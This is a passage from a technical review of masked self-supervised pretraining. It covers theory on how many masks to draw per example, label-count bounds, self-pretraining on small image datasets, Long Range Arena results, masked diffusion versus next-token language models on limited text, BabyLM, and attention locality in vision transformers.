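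Masking has no such advantage when every coordinate is equally noisy. The theory predicts that masked prediction and PCA then need the same number of examples to start finding the feature. *A Random Matrix Theory of Masked Self-Supervised Regression* (Wortsman, Gerace and colleagues, 2026) studies a related method that predicts each coordinate from all the others by linear regression. It finds that PCA strictly beats this method in a standard model with one shared feature. On sequences in which each value depends on the one before, masked regression can beat PCA, unless PCA keeps nearly as many directions as there are coordinates. The paper compares the methods by their error in reconstructing new data, which, as the example above shows, is not the same as how well they find the useful feature.

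Uneven noise can also be handled without masking, by dividing every coordinate by its standard deviation before applying PCA. In the three-coordinate example, this gives the signal direction a variance of 2 and the noise a variance of 1, so PCA picks the signal. In the simulations of Medina Moreira and colleagues, this rescaled PCA generally found the feature more accurately than masking did. Masking is still useful because it deals with the noise without a separate step to estimate it, and because it carries over to deep networks, where no equally simple correction exists.

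### How many masks per example

Masked autoencoders normally draw a new random mask each time they process an image. Medina Moreira and colleagues asked what this is worth, by comparing it with giving each example a fixed set of K masks and reusing them throughout training. When the shared feature is weak, the number of examples needed to start finding it, relative to the number needed with fresh masks, is

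1 + (1/K) · (1/(2ρ(1 − ρ)) − 1).

A heuristic argument leads to the same formula. An example is informative about a pair of coordinates only when a mask hides one and leaves the other visible, which happens with probability p = 2ρ(1 − ρ). With K fixed masks, the example's evidence about that pair has a weight w, the share of the masks that hide exactly one of the two. Uneven weights increase the number of examples needed, which is proportional to the mean of w² divided by the square of the mean of w. Since w has mean p and variance p(1 − p)/K, that ratio is 1 + (1 − p)/(pK).

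The table gives the relative number of examples for BERT's masking ratio, for an even split, and for the ratio that He and colleagues used on photographs.

| Masks per example | 15% hidden | 50% hidden | 75% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.92 | 2.00 | 2.67 |
| 2 | 2.46 | 1.50 | 1.83 |
| 4 | 1.73 | 1.25 | 1.42 |
| 10 | 1.29 | 1.10 | 1.17 |
| Fresh every time | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At a masking ratio of 0.75, a single fixed mask per example hides exactly one of a given pair of coordinates only 37.5% of the time, so training needs about 2.67 times as many examples. Using ten masks per example reduces the excess to 17%. The extra masks let the network extract more of the information about the feature that the examples already contain, which matters most when examples are scarce.

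This law has weaker support than the theorem because Medina Moreira and colleagues derived it with the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that usually gives correct answers but isn't a proof. Their simulations agreed with the underlying equations. The law also applies only to weak features. For a stronger feature, with 95% of the input hidden, the full equations give fresh masks an advantage of 4.2 to 5.2 times over a single fixed mask, depending on how the noise is distributed, whereas the simple law would give 10.5. Networks with the common ReLU activation follow a different formula, but they also need fewer examples as K rises.

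### Tests on real networks

Medina Moreira and colleagues then tested the prediction on three kinds of network. The first was a convolutional autoencoder with about 855,000 weights, trained on 40,000 images from CIFAR-10. They gave each image either 1 to 32 fixed masks or fresh masks, and used no cropping or flipping. Linear-probe accuracy generally rose with the number of fixed masks and approached the accuracy achieved with fresh masks.

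The second was a ViT-Base, pretrained for 100 passes on ImageNet-100, a subset with 127,000 training photographs in 100 classes. With three quarters of the patches hidden and no cropping or flipping during pretraining, the linear probe reached 25.3% with one fixed mask per photograph and 40.0% with fresh masks. Top-five accuracy, which counts a prediction as correct if the right class is among the network's top five, was 51.2% with fixed masks and 68.8% with fresh ones. A ViT that copied the whole image reached at most 39.0% top-five accuracy, after only six passes. Its probe accuracy then fell while its reconstructions kept improving, on both training and new images. The conflict that Balestriero and LeCun described thus appears in a full-sized transformer.

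These accuracies are low because the training runs were short. A model pretrained for 200 passes with fresh masks and no cropping or flipping, then tested with a longer probe, reached 61.5%. This is close to the 61.2% that other researchers reported for an ordinary masked autoencoder on the same photographs.

Cropping and flipping made the benefit of fresh masks easy to miss. A fixed mask hides the same positions on every pass, but if the training code first takes a new random crop, different parts of the picture land in those positions, so the prediction task changes even though the mask doesn't. When Medina Moreira and colleagues restored cropping and flipping, results with fixed masks improved greatly, closing most of the gap with fresh masks. Some of the gap remained in the convolutional autoencoder at high masking ratios. He and colleagues likewise saw only a small loss when they dropped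 random crops and flips but kept fresh masks, which fits the conclusion that either source of variety can largely replace the other.

The third network was BERT-Medium, a transformer with about 51 million weights, trained on 3.8 million text sequences with 15% of the tokens hidden. It processed every sequence 109 times, using either one fixed mask, ten fixed masks or a fresh mask each time. The table gives the average score on eight tests from GLUE, a standard set of language-understanding tasks.

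| Masks per sequence | Average GLUE score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 62.7 |
| 10 | 65.8 |
| Fresh every time | 66.4 |

Ten masks per sequence gave most of the gain, as expected from the law. An earlier study of RoBERTa, a retrained version of BERT, reported only modest gains from fresh masks, but its baseline already used ten masks per sequence. Fresh masks had the best average on every test but one of the eight. The exception was RTE, the entailment test with about 2,500 labelled examples, where all three versions did little better than guessing. The experiment therefore shows that more masks produce better features, but not that they make up for having very few labels.

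### Guarantees on the number of labels

The results so far concern whether pretraining finds a useful feature. *Predicting What You Already Know Helps* (Lee, Lei and colleagues, 2020) studies how many labelled examples a learner needs after pretraining. Each input is split into a visible part X₁ and a hidden part X₂. Pretraining learns ψ(X₁), the best prediction of X₂ from X₁. The learner then fits a linear model that predicts the label Y from ψ(X₁).

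Their key assumption is conditional independence, which means that once the label is known, the visible part gives no further information about the hidden part. In one of their examples, a network first learns to predict a picture's colours from a grey version, then learns to classify pictures as desert, forest or sea. The grey version helps to predict the colours mainly by showing which kind of scene it is.

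Under this assumption, the best prediction is a weighted average:

ψ(x₁) = Σ P(Y = y | x₁) · E[X₂ | Y = y],

with the sum running over the labels y. To put numbers in, suppose that the average red, green and blue values are (0.8, 0.7, 0.4) for deserts, (0.2, 0.5, 0.2) for forests and (0.1, 0.3, 0.7) for seas. If a grey picture is 70% likely to be a forest and 30% likely to be a sea, the best prediction of its colour is (0.17, 0.44, 0.35). No other mixture of the three average colours gives this result, so a linear function of the predicted colour can recover the 70% and the 30%. The network has learned the probability of each class without any labels. It would fail if the average colour of one class were itself a mixture of the others, and Lee and colleagues rule this out with a second assumption.

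The linear model then has few parameters to estimate. With k classes, n labelled examples and label noise of variance σ², its expected error exceeds the best possible by at most about σ²k/n, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. A linear model on the raw grey values of a 224 by 224 pixel image has 50,176 inputs, so its excess error would be of the order of 50,176σ²/n. With three classes, the bound after pretraining is about 3σ²/n.

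Real images violate the assumption. Even if one knows that a picture shows a cat, one visible ear still helps to predict the colour of the other. Lee and colleagues therefore allow extra hidden variables, such as breed and pose, and allow the independence to be only approximate. The bound becomes, roughly,

σ²d₂/n + (ε_CI² + ε_pre²)/β².

Here d₂ is the number of hidden values, ε_CI measures how far the data depart from conditional independence, ε_pre is the error left over from pretraining, and β measures how strongly the hidden part depends on the label and the extra variables. If the extra variables take m combinations of values, a further compression step replaces d₂ with km.

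This bound is much weaker. A masked autoencoder hides 112,896 pixel values per photograph, far more than the number of labels in any small dataset. Replacing that count with km helps only if m is small. With 1,000 classes and 100 combinations of breed, pose and lighting for each, km is 100,000, so the bound is uninformative for someone with a few hundred labels. It is more informative for a hospital distinguishing two or three conditions in scans taken in a standard position.

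The other two errors don't shrink as labels are added if the pretrained features stay frozen. Lee and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may be needed to remove them, which is consistent with the 11-point gap between linear probing and fine-tuning in He and colleagues' experiments. ε_pre also depends on the number of unlabelled examples. In the theorem, pretraining reduces the need for labels by relying on plentiful unlabelled data, so the result is of little use to a hospital with 500 scans in total.

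Text can come closer to the assumption. Lee and colleagues analysed a simple model in which each document mixes k topics and every word is drawn independently given the mixture. After a learner is trained to predict the words in one half of a document from the other half, the number of labels it needs for a later task is proportional to k.

### Contrastive learning and hidden causes

Lee and colleagues used the same analysis to prove a similar bound on the number of labelled examples needed for a variant of SimSiam, a joint-embedding method. The network learns a function of X₁ and a function of X₂ whose outputs agree, rather than predicting X₂ itself, and a constraint stops both functions from becoming constant. Predicting a hidden part and matching two views can therefore succeed for the same reason.

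*How Mask Matters* (Zhang, Wang and Wang, 2022) connects masked autoencoders to contrastive learning. If two masks leave different patches of a cat visible but hide the same ear, the network has to predict that ear from both sets of patches, which pulls their features together. Contrastive learning does this explicitly, by training on pairs of views that should match. It also pushes the features of different images apart. Masked autoencoders have no loss term that does this, so their features can collapse into a few dimensions. When Zhang and colleagues added a term that spreads the features out, the linear-probe accuracy of a ViT-Base on ImageNet-100 rose from 61.2% to 67.5%.

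Another account, by Kong, Ma and colleagues (2023) in *Understanding Masked Autoencoders via Hierarchical Latent Variable Models*, assumes that a few high-level causes, such as the kind of object, determine an image's parts, which determine its textures and finally its pixels. The visible and hidden patches share some of these causes, and a network needs exactly those to predict one set of patches from the other. Kong and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, a masked autoencoder recovers the shared causes. Which causes are shared depends on the patch size and the masking ratio. Other work, such as *Understanding and Enhancing Mask-Based Pretraining towards Universal Representations* (2025), uses linear regression to calculate how the masking ratio affects test error.

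### How far linear models speak for deep ones

Some evidence suggests that the linear results extend to nonlinear networks. Balestriero and LeCun proved that an autoencoder with a powerful nonlinear encoder behaves like a linear one at the start of training, and throughout training if its decoder is linear. In their experiments, convolutional and fully connected autoencoders also learned the high-variance directions first. According to *A Survey on Masked Autoencoder for Self-supervised Learning in Vision and Beyond* (2022), theorists have also proved that masked pretraining of a nonlinear autoencoder with one or two convolutional layers captures all the features that distinguish the classes, and therefore beats ordinary training with labels on later tasks.

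The model behind the mask-resampling theory has a single hidden unit and one feature to find, whose sign is the label, whereas a ViT must find thousands of features that depend on one another. Experiments on ViT and BERT confirm the theory's prediction that more masks help. They don't test the predicted size of the benefit, since nobody measured how many images the networks would have needed to reach equal accuracy with one mask and with fresh masks.

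The theory also doesn't account for differences between architectures. Its coordinates have no positions, so shuffling them wouldn't change the results. It gives a reason to expect masked prediction to beat copying in any network, including the convolutional one in the experiments, but no reason to expect a transformer to gain the most.

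## Whether pretraining needs data from outside the task

Pretraining usually gives the network more examples and trains it to predict something other than a label. Either change could explain the gain. Self-pretraining separates the two because it uses only the task's own training set. If it recovers most of the gain, a hospital with a few thousand scans may not need images from elsewhere.

He and colleagues' ImageNet result already came from self-pretraining, but on far more photographs than most people have, so results from smaller collections are more useful evidence.

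### Pretraining on fractions of ImageNet

In *Are Large-scale Datasets Necessary for Self-Supervised Pre-training?*, El-Nouby, Izacard and colleagues (2021) pretrained vision transformers on 1%, 10% and all of ImageNet. To avoid training less on the smaller subsets, they kept the number of weight updates equal, with 30,000 passes through the 1% subset, 3,000 through the 10% subset and 300 through the full set. They then fine-tuned each network on iNaturalist-2019, a set of 265,000 photographs of 1,010 species.

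Their own masked method, SplitMask, works as follows.

1. It divides the patches of a photograph into two halves, A and B.
2. An ordinary ViT encoder processes each half separately.
3. A decoder with two layers predicts the patches in B from the features of A, and the patches in A from the features of B.
4. It averages the decoder's outputs for each half into a single vector and applies a contrastive loss to the two vectors.

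SplitMask's decoder predicts which of 8,192 "visual words" a patch belongs to, rather than its pixels, a target taken from an earlier masked method, BEiT. BEiT got its visual words from a network that OpenAI had trained on a huge image collection for its image generator DALL-E, so even a BEiT pretrained on a few thousand pictures would have used outside data indirectly. El-Nouby and colleagues replaced this vocabulary with 8,192 random vectors and assigned each patch to the vector nearest in direction. Accuracy on iNaturalist-2019 was 75.2% with either vocabulary.

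The table gives accuracy on iNaturalist-2019 after each kind of pretraining. The last column is for COCO, whose 118,000 photographs mostly show cluttered scenes rather than a single object.

| Pretraining | 1% of ImageNet | 10% of ImageNet | All of ImageNet | COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With labels | 71.6 | 75.0 | 75.8 | not tested |
| DINO (joint-embedding) | 70.1 | 73.1 | 78.4 | 71.9 |
| BEiT (masked) | 74.1 | 74.5 | 75.2 | 74.4 |
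| SplitMask (masked) | 74.8 | 75.4 | 75.4 | 76.3 |

Increasing the number of pretraining photographs a hundredfold, from about 12,800, raised SplitMask's score by 0.6 points, BEiT's by 1.1 and DINO's by 8.3. The scores match those that El-Nouby and colleagues report elsewhere for a ViT-Small, which reached 67.5% when trained from random weights. Measured against that baseline, SplitMask got more than nine tenths of its gain from the smaller set. SplitMask's contrastive loss makes it partly a joint-embedding method, but BEiT has no such loss and gained only slightly more from the extra photographs.

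SplitMask's accuracy stopped rising once the pretraining set reached 5% of ImageNet. Pretraining on only 1,000 photographs, one per class, still added about four points over training from scratch. Keeping the number of updates constant with so few photographs means showing the network each one about 300,000 times.

Such long schedules are essential, so pretraining on a small collection needs fewer images but not less computation. On the 10% subset, accuracy kept improving until nearly 3,000 passes, then levelled off and fell slightly. Someone who pretrained on a small collection for the usual few hundred passes might wrongly conclude that the collection was too small.

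Large collections can still help. DINO pretrained on all of ImageNet beat every masked model in the table, so the best choice at this size depended on how many outside photographs were available. Only the pretraining set shrank. Fine-tuning always used the 265,000 labelled photographs in iNaturalist-2019, far more data than a project with 500 scans in total would have.

### Pretraining on the task's own images

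El-Nouby and colleagues also pretrained on the training images of seven classification tasks, without any ImageNet images. The table gives accuracy for ViT-Base. "Own images" means SplitMask with random visual words, and "ImageNet without labels" means the original BEiT.

| Task | Training images | From scratch | Own images | ImageNet without labels | ImageNet with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
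| iNaturalist 2018 | 437,513 | 59.6 | 74.6 | 71.6 | 73.2 |
| iNaturalist 2019 | 265,240 | 68.1 | 80.4 | 78.6 | 77.7 |
| Food-101 | 75,750 | 83.3 | 91.2 | 91.0 | 91.9 |
| Paintings | 52,867 | 37.6 | 72.0 | 71.5 | 73.8 |
| Sketches | 49,115 | 34.9 | 72.1 | 71.4 | 72.6 |
| Clip art | 34,019 | 41.9 | 79.3 | 78.0 | 80.0 |
| Stanford Cars | 8,144 | 36.9 | 93.1 | 93.9 | 92.1 |

On every task, pretraining on the task's own images came within two points of the best ImageNet pretraining or beat it. However, SplitMask has some advantage over BEiT as a method. BEiT pretrained on the task's own images beat BEiT pretrained on ImageNet by 0.7 or 0.8 points on the three largest sets, but lost by 0.8 points on paintings and 1.2 on cars. This hints that outside images begin to matter when the task has fewer images of its own, though the differences are small.

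The gains over training from scratch look enormous partly because the baseline is weak. El-Nouby and colleagues quote a ResNet-50 that other researchers trained without outside data. It scored 63.9% on clip art, 53.5% on paintings and 59.6% on sketches, far above the from-scratch ViT, but the self-pretrained ViT still beat it by 12 to 19 points. On the smaller datasets, the ViT was also pretrained for up to 5,000 passes and fine-tuned for only 300, and there is no from-scratch run of comparable length for these tasks. Extra training alone is unlikely to explain the whole gap, since very long training from scratch did not close it in Steiner and colleagues' experiments.

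Object detection on COCO partly tests whether pretraining needs outside data. A ViT-Base detector scored 40.7 when trained from scratch and 43.0 when El-Nouby and colleagues doubled its training. Pretraining on COCO's own images raised the score to 46.8, compared with 45.5 for pretraining on ImageNet with labels. Pretraining on COCO with DINO, a joint-embedding method, gave only 43.1. El-Nouby and colleagues suspect that joint-embedding methods do worse here because they assume two crops of a photograph show the same object, which is often false in crowded street scenes.

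Pretraining can also overfit on very small datasets. Matching ImageNet's number of updates on Stanford Cars would take about 45,000 passes over the data, but fine-tuned accuracy dropped sharply once pretraining went beyond 5,000. El-Nouby and colleagues delayed overfitting on the smallest sets by hiding 75% of the patches instead of half and by distorting colours. Using new masks on each pass evidently doesn't prevent overfitting indefinitely. The 1% subset of ImageNet has only 1.6 times as many pictures as Stanford Cars, yet it still gave good features after 30,000 passes. One possible reason is that its pictures are more varied, covering 1,000 kinds of object rather than only cars.

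Objectives other than masking can also work this way. Gani, Naseer and Yaqub (2022), in *How to Train Vision Transformer on Small-scale Datasets?*, adapted DINO to tiny images by using larger crops and a much smaller output layer. They pretrained a ViT with 2.8 million weights for 200 passes and fine-tuned it for 100, without any outside images. Compared with training from scratch, accuracy rose from 73.8% to 79.2% on CIFAR-100 and from 57.1% to 63.4% on Tiny-ImageNet. A 110-layer ResNet reached 76.2% and 59.8%. Two other joint-embedding methods did much worse than DINO on CIFAR-100 with the same ViT: SimCLR scored 74.8%, and MoCo v3 scored 72.2%, below training from scratch. DINO's poor results on small sets in the Meta study may therefore be partly due to settings that suit ImageNet. Gani and colleagues' ViT reached only 43.9% on Stanford Cars, half of what SplitMask achieved, but their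 network was thirty times smaller, so this comparison is weak evidence about the methods.

### Long Range Arena

For sequences, the best-known evidence comes from the Long Range Arena, a benchmark that Tay, Dehghani and colleagues designed to test whether efficient variants of the transformer can handle long inputs. It has six tasks:

- ListOps: work out nested operations on digits, such as the largest of 2, 9 and the smallest of 4 and 7. Inputs have up to 2,000 tokens.
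- Text: decide whether a film review is positive or negative, reading it one character at a time.
- Retrieval: decide whether two scientific papers have a citation link, also from characters.
- Image: classify a grey CIFAR-10 picture given as a row of 1,024 pixels.
- Pathfinder: decide whether a dashed line joins two points, again in 1,024 pixels.
- PathX: the same with 16,384 pixels.

In the three visual tasks, the network may not use any information about the picture's two-dimensional layout. The original transformer averaged 53.7%, a figure that includes 50% for PathX, where it did no better than guessing. S4, a state-space model, later reached 86.1%. Its core is a recurrence without a nonlinear step,

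h_t = A h_(t−1) + B x_t, y_t = C h_t,

where A, B and C are matrices. Writing the recurrence out gives y_t = Σ C Aᵏ B x_(t−k), with k running over all earlier steps, so S4 amounts to a convolution as long as the sequence. Its designers chose the starting value of A so that the influence of an input fades slowly with distance. Many researchers took the gap of 32 points as proof that attention can't cope with long sequences.

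Amos, Berant and Gupta (2023), in *Never Train from Scratch*, suspected that random starting weights were the cause instead. They pretrained each model on the task's own training sequences and then fine-tuned it with labels. In masked pretraining, they hid 50% of the tokens in the visual tasks, 15% in the text tasks and 10% in ListOps. The table gives test accuracy.

| Model | ListOps | Text | Retrieval | Image | Pathfinder | PathX | Average |
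|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original transformer, from scratch | 36.4 | 64.3 | 57.5 | 42.4 | 71.4 | chance | 53.7 |
| Original transformer, pretrained | 59.8 | 89.3 | 88.6 | 74.2 | 88.5 | 87.7 | 81.3 |
| Larger transformer, from scratch | 47.9 | 79.1 | 82.3 | 75.0 | 76.6 | 84.7 | 74.3 |
| Larger transformer, pretrained | 61.5 | 91.0 | 91.6 | 86.0 | 94.2 | 93.0 | 86.2 |
| S4, from scratch | 59.6 | 86.8 | 90.9 | 88.7 | 94.2 | 96.4 | 86.1 |
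| S4, pretrained | 61.3 | 90.3 | 88.7 | 89.4 | 94.9 | 96.9 | 86.8 |

The larger transformers also used rotary position embeddings and averaged 74.3% without pretraining. Roughly 20 points of the gap therefore came from small models, poor position encodings and perhaps other training settings, and pretraining closed the rest. Predicting the next token worked as well as masking, averaging 81.8% for the original transformer, so the benefit doesn't seem specific to masking.

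Pretraining takes extra computation, so Amos and colleagues checked whether that explained the gain. They fixed the total number of passes at 150 for Image and 30 for Text and varied the share spent on pretraining. With a fifth of the passes spent on pretraining, the transformer's score rose from 75.0% to 84.5% on Image and from 79.1% to 90.2% on Text. S4 gained two points on Text and nothing on Image. Most of the networks trained from scratch had already fitted the training set almost perfectly, so more of the same training would not have helped.

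The test on small subsets is most relevant to scarce data, but Amos and colleagues ran it only on S4. They drew random fractions of the Image and Text training sets, from 0.5% (225 pictures or 125 reviews) to 100%, and kept the number of pretraining steps fixed. The relative gain from pretraining was modest on the full sets and reached as much as 30% on small fractions. Transformers have more to gain than S4 on the full sets, so the effect on small fractions might be at least as large for them, but this is a guess that has not been tested.

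They also fine-tuned Pythia 70M, a small language model that EleutherAI had pretrained on a large general text collection. It averaged 68.0%, better than the same design trained from random weights (62.8%) but worse than the larger transformer trained from scratch (74.3%). This is not an entirely fair test of outside data, because the benchmark requires single characters or pixels as tokens, whereas Pythia had learned from pieces of words. Even so, pretraining on text raised the score on Image from 52.6% to 67.4%, although the text had taught the model nothing directly about rows of pixels. Some of the benefit of pretraining apparently has little to do with the content of the data, as the gain that Shinnick and colleagues got from a warm-up on algorithmic sequences also suggests.

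Self-pretraining seems to teach a network the layout of its own data. After S4 was pretrained on PathX, the influence of earlier pixels peaked at multiples of 128, the image width, so the model had learned the row structure from a flat list of pixels. Results on other signals were mixed. Pretraining raised a transformer's accuracy on spoken commands from 86.9% to 91.5%, but made it slightly worse on three tasks that estimate vital signs from heart and pulse recordings, where both architectures were already close to perfect.

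### What the Long Range Arena measures

*The Benchmark Lottery* (2021), an early critique of the benchmark, compared how eleven efficient transformers ranked on different selections of its tasks. Four different models came first on five individual tasks, and none of the four had the best overall score. The average score therefore depends heavily on which tasks the designers chose.

A more damaging objection is that the tasks may not need long-range information. In *On the locality bias and results in the Long Range Arena*, Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues (2025) trained plain convolutional networks whose filters could reach only a fixed distance. On the film reviews, a network with four layers and filters of width five scored 89.0%, although each of its features depends on at most eight characters to either side, about a word or two. MEGA, the best model on the benchmark at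 the time, scored 90.4%. On Retrieval, the same narrow filters scored 90.3% and MEGA scored 91.3%.

On Pathfinder, a convolutional network with filters of width 61 reached 72.3% accuracy, while MEGA reached 96.0%. Guessing gives 50%, so the convolutional network achieved only about half of the possible improvement. Miralles-González and colleagues are therefore too generous when they say that small convolutions come fairly close to the best results on every task.

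They also matched Amos and colleagues' transformer without a separate pretraining stage, averaging 85.7% against 84.9% on the five tasks other than PathX. A rotary transformer without their training techniques averaged 65.0%. But their techniques add information in other ways. They distorted the CIFAR-10 images, added easier examples to Pathfinder, and shuffled the operands in ListOps, which doesn't change the answer. They had no such method for the two text tasks, so they hid some of the characters and trained the network to predict them while it learned the labelled task. Their result shows that masked prediction doesn't have to come before training on the labelled task.

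*Viewing Transformers Through the Lens of Long Convolutions Layers* (Zimerman and Wolf, 2024) improved transformers on the Long Range Arena by building locality and smoothness into attention. These assumptions therefore help whether they are built in by hand, taught through altered data, or learned by reconstructing masked tokens. This makes the benchmark weaker evidence about long sequences but fairly good evidence about scarce data, because the results suggest that the transformers lacked information about which tokens are near each other, and that their own training sequences were enough to supply it.

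Pretraining on the task's own data also helps with ordinary text classification. The film-review task has only 25,000 training reviews, and pretraining on them raised the larger transformer's accuracy from 79.1% to 91.0%. Amos and colleagues also cite Krishna, Garg and colleagues, who found several language tasks on which pretraining on the task's own text worked about as well as using a model pretrained on a large corpus.

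### Many passes over the same text

For a language model, predicting text is already the main task, so the question is whether the model learns more from a fixed corpus by predicting hidden words than by predicting the next word. Masked diffusion models allow a direct comparison. During training, such a model hides a random fraction of the tokens in each sequence, anywhere between 0 and 1, and predicts them from the words on both sides. To generate text, it starts with every token hidden and fills them in over several steps.

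Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, trained 100 diffusion models and 100 autoregressive (next-token) models on 25, 50 or 100 million tokens of web text, for up to 800 passes over the data. The next-token models were far better after a single pass. On 100 million tokens, however, the best next-token model stopped improving after 50 passes, at a loss of 3.71 (perplexity about 41), while the best diffusion model reached 3.55 (perplexity about 35) after 500 passes and showed no sign of overfitting.

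Their explanation is that a next-token model is trained on the same predictions in every pass over the data, whereas random masks change them each time. To test this, they trained next-token models on the same text in several fixed shuffled orders as well as from left to right. With 16 orders, the loss after 100 passes came close to that of diffusion.

Diffusion's advantage carried over to some tests of knowledge and reasoning. On SciQ, a set of science questions, the best diffusion model trained on 100 million tokens scored 68.7% and the best next-token model 58.1%. On several other tests, both scored close to chance. The advantage also requires a lot of computation. By the paper's fitted formula, the computation diffusion needs to overtake next-token training grows as the 2.17th power of the corpus size, so doubling the text multiplies it by about 4.5.

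All these models used a weight decay of 0.1, a common default. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, using a model with 257 million weights and 100 million tokens from a different web collection. They then made the weight decay much stronger.

| Weight decay | Next-token loss | Masked diffusion loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.88 | 3.60 |
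| Much stronger | 3.42 | 3.48 |

Diffusion's lead disappeared. Its small deficit in the second row doesn't show that it is worse, because the diffusion figure is only an upper limit on the model's true loss, and the model's other settings were not tuned for the stronger penalty. An earlier study, *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025), had similarly found that most of the data efficiency came from randomly dropping input tokens, and that next-token models with dropout and weight decay did as well or better. Vicentino (2026), in *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models*, saw the same difference in overfitting on 50 million tokens of simple stories. The next-token model began to overfit after about five passes, while the diffusion model was still improving when training stopped after nearly seven. Vicentino warns that the two losses measure different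 things and can't be compared directly.

So masked prediction looked much better than next-token prediction on a fixed corpus largely because the next-token models were badly regularised. Brigato and colleagues had found the same problem in research on small image datasets.

Something of the advantage remains, however. Xu and colleagues kept the next-token objective and the strong weight decay and added a second loss, for predicting the next token when random tokens in the input are hidden:

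loss = L(x) + λ · L(x̃).

Here x is the clean text, x̃ is the text with hidden tokens, and λ is the weight of the second term. Training with this objective lowered the loss for every model size and random seed on 100 million tokens. The gain grew from about 0.006 for a model with 72 million parameters to 0.03 for one with 1.4 billion, as one would expect if larger models are more prone to memorise. Prabhudesai and colleagues had found that hiding input tokens did not help next-token models, but they used the weaker weight decay and had no second loss on clean text.

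Xu and colleagues estimate from a fitted scaling law that, for corpora of 200 to 400 million tokens, the added loss helps about as much as having 1.3 times as much text. This estimate is an extrapolation to infinitely large models. The added loss had an uneven effect on later tasks. The 1.4-billion-weight model improved by 10 points on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, but only from 45% to 55%, when guessing gives 50%. It gained about two points on SciQ.

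### BabyLM

The BabyLM challenge is a yearly competition to train language models on roughly as many words as a child hears. Its standard tracks allow at most 10 million or 100 million words and, according to *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026), at most 10 passes over them, with no limit on computation per pass. *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) describes the 2026 evaluation as a mix of grammar and world knowledge tests without further training, classification tasks with fine-tuning, and comparisons with human reading times and the ages at which children learn words.

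Masked models have done well. In 2025, Edman and Fraser's masked model, whose masking distribution changes during training, won the language-task ranking of the 10-million-word track. *Mask and You Shall Receive* (2025) compares its scores with those of GPT-BERT, a strong baseline that combines masked and next-token prediction.

| Test | Masked winner | GPT-BERT baseline |
|---|---|---|
| BLiMP (choosing the grammatical sentence of a pair) | 71.4 | 70.4 |
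| BLiMP supplement | 59.2 | 63.7 |
| EWoK (basic world knowledge) | 51.0 | 50.0 |
| COMPS (properties of concepts) | 54.2 | 53.5 |

These margins are tiny, and the winner leads by a point or less on three of the four tests. Most of its lead in the total score came from the fine-tuned classification tasks and an object-tracking test. The paper questions the scoring, because a model whose training went wrong through a mistake had the highest total.

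Masked and next-token objectives both remain in use. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026), the call for the 2026 competition, keeps GPT-BERT as its main baseline and includes a next-token GPT-2 Small as a naive baseline. In *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026), 13 of the 18 entries were masked models of the BERT family. One of the top entries was a masked encoder with 104 million weights, trained for 60 passes with an extra task of predicting pronunciation. But next-token models came fifth and seventh, ahead of the masked models in eighth and ninth place, and all four had total scores between 48 and 51. The competition can't isolate the effect of the objective because every team changes several things at once. Ten passes are also too few for diffusion models to benefit from their main strength, which is tolerating repeated data.

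### An experiment that would settle it

The image studies vary the number of pretraining images but keep many labelled ones, while the only sequence test with a few hundred examples used S4 rather than a transformer. A decisive experiment would give a transformer 500, 5,000 and 50,000 images from one task and compare four starting points: random weights, pretraining on those images alone, pretraining on the same number of unrelated images, and pretraining on a million unrelated images. Every arm, including the one with random weights, would get the same total computation and its own search for a good training recipe. If pretraining on 500 of the task's own images did as well as pretraining on a million others, the benefit would come from the pretraining objective rather than from outside data. If it did so at 50,000 but not at 500, outside data would be a substitute for images that the task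 lacks, and a hospital could use the crossing point to decide whether to collect more of its own images or use outside ones.

For text, the equivalent experiment is to train models with masked, next-token and combined objectives on 10 million and 100 million words, tune the weight decay and number of passes separately for each, and compare the models on the same fine-tuned tasks. Comparing losses isn't enough because the masked loss is only a bound. Most of the published differences are also small enough that a better-tuned baseline could reverse them.

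## Whether masked pretraining repairs a weakness of transformers or helps every architecture

If masked pretraining works by giving a transformer the inductive biases built into convolution, a pretrained transformer should behave more like a convolutional network, and a convolutional network should gain less from pretraining than a transformer does. The evidence supports both predictions only partly. Masked pretraining makes attention more local, but local attention and high accuracy don't always occur together. Convolutional networks also gain from masked pretraining, in some tests as much as transformers do.

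### Attention distance

The usual test of the first prediction measures attention distance, the average distance in the image over which an attention head gathers information. If a head gives patch j the weight a(i, j) when it updates patch i, its attention distance is

(1/N) · Σᵢ Σⱼ a(i, j) · ‖pᵢ − pⱼ‖,

where N is the number of patches and pᵢ is the position of patch i. On a ViT's grid of 14 by 14 patches, each 16 pixels wide, a head that spread its attention evenly over the whole picture would score about 117 pixels. A head that averaged each patch with its eight neighbours, as a 3 by 3 convolution could, would score about 17. The measure captures locality but not translation equivariance.

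When a ViT is trained with labels, how local its attention becomes depends on how much data it has for its size. Santiago Toledo and Martínez report that Raghu and colleagues found short-range attention heads in the lower layers of ViTs trained on JFT's roughly 300 million photographs. When trained on ImageNet alone, ViT-Large and ViT-Huge had no such heads, while a ViT-Base with 32-pixel patches became somewhat local. This fits the first prediction well, since ViT-Large also did worse than ViT-Base after training on ImageNet alone.

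*Revealing the Dark Secrets of Masked Image Modeling* (Xie, Geng et al., 2022) compared the same ViT-Base trained with labels, with the joint-embedding method MoCo v3, and with SimMIM, a masked method that passes mask tokens through the encoder and predicts pixels with a single linear layer. The first two networks attended locally in the lower layers and globally in the upper ones. SimMIM's network had both short-range and long-range heads in every layer, and its average attention distance fell slightly towards the output. Its heads also attended to different patches from one another in every layer, whereas in the other two networks the heads became nearly identical in the last three layers.

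*What Do Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Learn?* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2023) found the same contrast between MoCo v3 and SimMIM. In MoCo's later layers, different patches had almost the same attention map, which outlined the main object. The researchers also found that restricting attention to nearby patches lowered linear-probe accuracy but raised fine-tuned accuracy. Masked pretraining has the same two effects relative to joint-embedding methods, which suggests that locality is part of the cause.

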